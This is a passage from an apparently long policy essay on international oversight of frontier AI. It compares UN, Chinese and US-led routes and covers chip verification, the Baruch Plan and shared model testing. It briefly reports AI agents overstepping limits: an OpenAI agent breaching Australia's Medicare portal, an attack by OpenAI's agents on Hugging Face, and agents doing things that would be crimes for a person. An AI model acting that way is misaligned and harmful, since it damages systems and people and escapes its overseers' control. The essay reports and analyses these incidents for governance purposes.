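| Number of chips | Ownership register, serial numbers and visits | Feasible, but no international register exists | Smuggled chips and secret production |
| Location of chips | Time taken to exchange signals with known servers | Nvidia developed software for this in 2025; customers can choose not to use it | Chips that are offline or lack the software |
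| Training runs | Monitoring devices, saved records and repeated calculations | Mostly proposals and prototypes | Work on undeclared chips |
| Copies of a model | None that is reliable | Not ready | Almost any copy |

Model weights are harder to track than plutonium. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. The weights emit no radiation, and a thief can copy them without removing the original. Better algorithms also make inspection harder, because a secret project needs fewer chips. If training became three times as efficient every year, a project that needs 2,900 H100s today would need fewer than 1,000 next year.

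#### Research on verification

The most useful recent survey is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues. They looked at rules for projects that use thousands of advanced chips and found six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. They concluded that countries could eventually verify compliance with such rules without revealing all their secrets, but many of the technologies have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

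Using several independent methods matters because each one can fail. If each of six methods had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the violation would have less than a 2% chance of escaping all of them. But a government that controlled the site and the staff could probably defeat several methods at once, making the violation more likely to escape detection.

Checking a training run is the hardest technical problem. The developer could save copies of the model during training and keep a record of the data and code. Inspectors would then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training, and if the results did not match the saved copies, they would know that the record was false. But the inspectors would need access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets, so both countries would have to trust the computers and the people doing the check.

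*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, shows how strict a treaty might have to be. Its proposed treaty would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. It would also restrict some research on algorithms, because better algorithms would weaken the limits on computing power. An agreement that covered only the largest training runs would be much easier to monitor, because inspecting a few dozen enormous data centres would be enough.

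### The Baruch Plan

The United States has tried before to lead international control of a technology in which it was ahead. In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, including uranium mining, and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

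The Soviet Union objected to this order of events. It would have had to open its territory to inspectors and put its nuclear industry under the authority while the Americans still had the only bombs. It also expected the United States and its allies to have a majority in the authority, and without a veto it could not have blocked their decisions. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones, then work out the controls. The Americans refused to give up their bombs before anyone could check that others were not building them.

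In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. Stalin had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb as fast as possible, so he might have rejected even a more generous offer. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly by testing its first bomb in 1949. The IAEA opened in 1957, with far weaker powers than Baruch had wanted.

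A US-led AI body would similarly ask China to have its labs submit their models to testers who work with American national security agencies, while American labs kept their lead and Washington kept its limits on chips. The US also has less to bargain with than it had in 1946, because Chinese labs are only months behind. But it could offer something Baruch did not, such as access to chips at the start of the agreement instead of the end.

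### Trust and speed

The main objection to American leadership is that the United States would be overseeing a competition it is also trying to win. Its officials could set the thresholds to suit American companies, delay a foreign competitor's model, or pass on what the testers learned about it. Trager and colleagues warn that governments may use a monitoring body to look for the secrets of other countries' labs. They think the IAEA had an easier start because the nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, while the leading AI powers have less in common.

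Independence would also make the results more believable when they favour American companies. The paper quotes Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared the agency's work to inspecting a lift, where a sign saying that the owner had done the inspection would not be very convincing.

The argument for starting with a US-led body is that a treaty would take too long. More than two decades passed between the Baruch Plan and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence within a few years. Kellerman, in *AI – Who Must Lead?*, infers that Hassabis thought it better to start in one country than not to start at all. Trager and colleagues also see a case for beginning with a small group of countries and adding more later. The money-laundering task force did this successfully, though countries could more easily agree to deny drug cartels bank accounts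 than they will agree on who may build the most powerful AI.

Starting with a national body makes sense for developing the tests, because a small team can improve them quickly and other countries can adopt the ones that work. But a national body is poorly suited to deciding which countries get chips and models. The United States could reduce suspicion by publishing its thresholds, applying them to its own labs first, and letting foreign institutes repeat the tests on American models. Britain's AI Security Institute would be the obvious one to start with, but in September OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to withhold new models from it.

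## The United Nations and Chinese alternatives

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal for governments to oversee frontier AI together, through existing international bodies and possibly a new institution. Støre had been in close contact with other leaders about AI for at least a week. He says in NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products. China had proposed its own organisation more than a year earlier. Both plans would give a say to countries that a US-led body might leave out, but neither gives anyone power over an American lab.

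### The Call for Control

The official text is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
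- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

Reports differ on how many countries signed. The Finnish page lists 22 names, including two from Finland (Stubb and the prime minister, Petteri Orpo) and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The list covers 20 countries: Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The statement was open to new signatures, so another country may have joined overnight, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice.

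The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. None of the signatories is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the leading Chinese labs, so the governments with the most legal power over frontier developers were all missing. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

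The Call asks companies to make testing mandatory, but a company can do that only for itself, and binding its competitors would take a law. The Call is also cautious in its request for an institution, since it asks UN members only to "explore" the idea.

If testers found that a new American model crossed an agreed threshold for biological weapons, the proposed institution could call a meeting where governments could prepare their defences or agree on a response. Only the US government could make the company hold the model back. An early warning would still be useful, and Australia had none when an OpenAI agent breached its Medicare portal in June. But to give a warning, the institution would need test results from a lab or government that had no duty to share them.

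### What the Security Council heard

France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

Stanciuc's *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license nuclear power. Licensing requires a developer to show that a system is safe enough before going ahead. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he also asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He cited the year's incidents to argue that action was urgent, and *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech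 at the UN Security Council* notes that AI agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them.

Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for a fast, accurate system for reporting and classifying incidents. He also wanted secure channels for governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators to warn one another about new vulnerabilities. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Taken literally, this is much stricter than OpenAI's June plan, which lets a developer release a model against CAISI's advice. In Xinhua's account, Altman does not say who would judge the evidence.

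Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their promises. Finally, he called for global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying governments of incidents that affect global security. These proposals are more open to China than his coalition of democracies, though he could consistently want both, since countries can ban a weapon together without sharing chips.

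All three wanted incident reporting, which is probably the easiest part to agree on because it does not require anyone to delay a model. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, would go further and require companies to share full records of what an agent did. His company had suffered the July attack by OpenAI's agents, so he knew how much a victim can learn from such records. But these records can contain customers' data and working attack methods, so a reporting system would need rules on who could read them.

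The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. At the meeting, the United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China risks little by taking this position as long as an American veto makes binding controls unlikely. In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's Aguirre (2026) welcomed that week's calls for pacing and coordination but thought the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions.

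### The UN's scientific panel

Bengio also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025 (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025) describes the meetings that followed as part of a major UN effort to assess the technology and consider curbs on it.

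The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can come from the same country. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and write an annual summary report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can also write shorter briefs on particular subjects. Governments discuss the findings at an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

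The panel has no mandate to cover military AI, and it cannot demand access to a model, inspect a lab or order anyone to do anything. For example, it can tell governments that pre-release tests miss many dangerous behaviours, but it cannot run a better test or recommend that a particular model stay off the market.

The closest precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988. Its first report, in 1990, gave governments a common account of the science, and two years later they agreed on a climate treaty. But climate scientists could publish most of their data, while much of the best evidence on frontier AI is inside the labs. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative about the acceleration of Anthropic's research, and a panel that reviews existing research will usually see less than METR did.

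The panel's value therefore depends on whether governments and labs give it evidence they would not otherwise publish. Labs would be more likely to share such evidence if they trusted the panel to keep it confidential, but a scientific panel persuades people partly by showing its evidence. The panel could let a few members examine confidential data under strict rules and publish only whether the data supported the report's conclusions.

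The UN also moves slowly. Its members promised to create the panel in September 2024, and the General Assembly approved the 40 scientists in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. At METR's recent doubling time of about 129 days, the length of tasks that the best models can complete would have grown roughly fifteenfold in those 17 months.

### China's organisation

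In October 2023, President Xi Jinping set out China's general position in the Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it supports UN discussions about an institution to govern it.

Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. China's government said it would be open to all countries and would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Xi promoted the idea again at a summit of Pacific economies that November. At the end of 2025 the organisation was still at the planning stage, and China was consulting countries that might join.

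Chinese officials said the organisation would have three main functions: helping countries work together on AI research and its practical uses, helping developing countries build skills and infrastructure, and bringing national rules and technical standards closer together. They also said it would respect differences between countries' policies and complement the UN.

These functions are much broader than those Hassabis proposed, but they do not include his central one, which is to test frontier models before release and stop dangerous ones. A standard that respects every country's policies is also unlikely to force any country to change them. The plan mainly offers technology and influence to countries that have little of either, and safety is only one of several subjects it covers.

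China's official texts make its objections to a US-led body fairly clear. In its 2023 initiative, China opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and criticised "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. In 2025 Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. From Beijing's perspective, the chip controls are the clearest example of these practices.

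The objection fairly describes Amodei's coalition. It fits Hassabis's plan less well, but Chinese labs would still have to submit models to a body under American supervision. China's organisation would have a similar problem, because its host would also be a competitor in AI. American labs would have no more reason to trust testers in Shanghai than Moonshot would to trust testers in Washington.

China already regulates AI at home more firmly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the Chinese public. Reuters also mentions rules on algorithms, training data and labels for AI-generated content. The assessments were designed largely to control political and other prohibited content, and the 2023 rules do not cover services offered only abroad. But Chinese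 officials are used to deciding whether a model may launch, so they could add tests for biological or cyber abilities without creating a new kind of regulation.

### States without a frontier lab

Most countries worry mainly about whether they will be able to use frontier models at all. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) sets out three options. Countries can adopt foreign systems and accept that another state may restrict the service, withhold the best models or steal data. They can limit their use of AI and risk falling behind economically and militarily. Or mid-sized economies, which the memo calls "AI bridge powers", can pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models.

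European leaders tried to improve the first choice in June, days after the export order that cut off Fable 5. According to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), von der Leyen told the G7 that it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides for Europeans to have safe access to the best AI models. She pointed out that Europe and the United States already relied on each other's technology. A government that depends on American models has good reason to support a US-led body that guarantees access, even if it has little influence over the rules.

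Chinese labs offer a different kind of security when they publish their weights, because a ministry that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing or Washington decides, though it may not get the next version. This makes strict limits on open weights unattractive to many countries, so a watchdog that asks them to give up free models for safety will have to offer something in return.

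Pooling resources would give countries the most independence, but it would be expensive. At 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 would need almost ten months for a training run of 10²⁷ operations. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $3 billion, which Germany, Canada and a few partners could afford. But most of the chips would have to come from American companies, so the project would still depend on US export policy at first.

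The Call offers these states less than they want. It promises not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, but the practical help it describes is access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Kenya or Moldova would learn more about whether a model was safe but would gain no right to use it. That information would still be useful, because a country that cannot test a model has to rely on the seller's claims about its safety.

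### Voluntary agreements

Some of the Call's supporters went ahead without waiting for a new UN institution. On 9 November, the leaders of France and five countries that had signed the Call (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) signed a declaration in Paris, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French lab Mistral AI. Google, Meta and xAI were not among them.

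The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also agreed to publish their evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings, and to build a public collection that might include test methods and results. This would make it easier for small countries to compare models. The declaration is a political promise rather than a treaty, and it creates no international regulator because national authorities would set or recognise the safety standards.

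The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are also voluntary, which makes them weaker than the mandatory testing the Call proposes. Voluntary principles can help companies and governments agree on definitions, but labs can ignore them.

### Comparing the routes

In the table, the UN route means the institution proposed in the Call together with the scientific panel. The Chinese route is the organisation as China described it in 2025, and the US-led route is a national test that other countries later adopt.

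| | United Nations | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Potentially all 193 UN members | Open to all countries | American at first, then willing partners |
| Speed | Slow unless the great powers agree | Fast to found, slower to agree on standards | Months for voluntary tests, longer for a law |
| Technical capacity | Strong scientists, but no testing staff | Access to Chinese expertise, but no testing role in the plan | The leading labs, CAISI and help from allied institutes |
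| Power over leading labs | None without national governments | None over American labs, some over Chinese ones if Beijing agrees | Strong over American labs if Congress acts |
| Legitimacy | Broadest, though the US objects | Attractive to developing countries, but led by a competitor | Weak among countries excluded from decisions |

Only the US-led route could soon require a dangerous American model to be tested. This is a large advantage because American labs make the strongest public models. But compulsory testing needs a law that Congress has not passed, and the administration opposes robust regulation. Without that law, the American body would have about as much formal power over a model's release as the UN would.

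The UN has the best claim to speak for people who will be affected by frontier AI but have no influence over its makers. It is poorly suited to running the tests, because new ones are needed every few months and 193 governments cannot negotiate each one. It could instead approve general rules and leave the details to technical institutes. The UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 12 November, commits Norway, one of the Call's founders, to working more closely with Britain on AI security and international governance. This could give the UN effort access to some of AISI's experience.

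China's organisation could do useful work on training and infrastructure even if it never regulated anyone. The danger is that it and an American coalition would write incompatible standards and each offer technology to countries that chose its side. Labs would then have to pass two sets of tests, and each government would have a reason to keep its own tests easy.

### Shared tests

The routes can use the same tests without a common headquarters. The international network of testing institutes has already agreed on guidance for measuring models. The Paris declaration proposes using the network to make results comparable and available to more countries. China is not a member, so it would have to join or make a separate arrangement.

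Governments could begin by agreeing on the test tasks, the computing power a model may use, and how to score the results. Each would test the models made in its own country and share the scores with the others. They could share harmless tasks freely but would need to keep the most dangerous ones secret, since a good test of hacking or pathogen design may also teach someone how to do it.

It would be easy to report a falsely low score. American testers can check Chinese open-weight models by downloading them, but Chinese testers cannot download a closed American model. A fair exchange would have to correct for this, for example by having an institute in Singapore, which signed the Call and belongs to the network, repeat a random sample of each side's tests through a secure connection. Washington would have to accept that outsiders might find something embarrassing, and Beijing would have to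 let the institute test any closed models that Chinese labs kept for themselves.

There is some precedent for the two governments supporting the same modest step. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping developing countries, and each country co-sponsored the other's. Neither resolution was binding, and relations over AI have since worsened. But shared definitions and incident reports would require little more of the two governments than those resolutions did, and would be much more useful.

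### A narrow agreement on biological weapons

Amodei's example is the best candidate for a binding agreement, because neither government gains if a small group can make a pandemic. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed at Seoul in 2024 that frontier AI could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. China did not sign the agreement.

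A simple ban on using AI to make biological weapons would add little. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans states from developing such weapons by any method, and terrorists would ignore a new ban too. A useful agreement would have to impose duties on the people who build and release AI models.

The Security Council did something similar in 2004, when it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to pass and enforce laws against non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The vote was unanimous and came only seven months after President George W. Bush requested the resolution. A resolution on AI could require each government to have its frontier labs' models tested for biological abilities, require strong safeguards, and report serious failures. National regulators would enforce the rules, so the United States would not have to admit foreign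 inspectors to its labs. That might make the idea easier to reconcile with the country's rejection of international controls.

Verification would be the weak point. The 1972 convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, while China has long supported a binding one. But in September 2025 Trump proposed using AI to help verify the convention, so both governments have at least said they want better checks. Shared tests would be a reasonable place to start, because they could show whether a released model gave dangerous help, and inspectors would not need to search military laboratories.

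A clause on open weights would be the hardest to negotiate. A serious agreement would have to stop labs from publishing the weights of any model that gave novices substantial help with a pathogen. China would have to accept a limit on the open models that have attracted users to its labs worldwide, and the United States would need a law to hold its own labs to the same rule.
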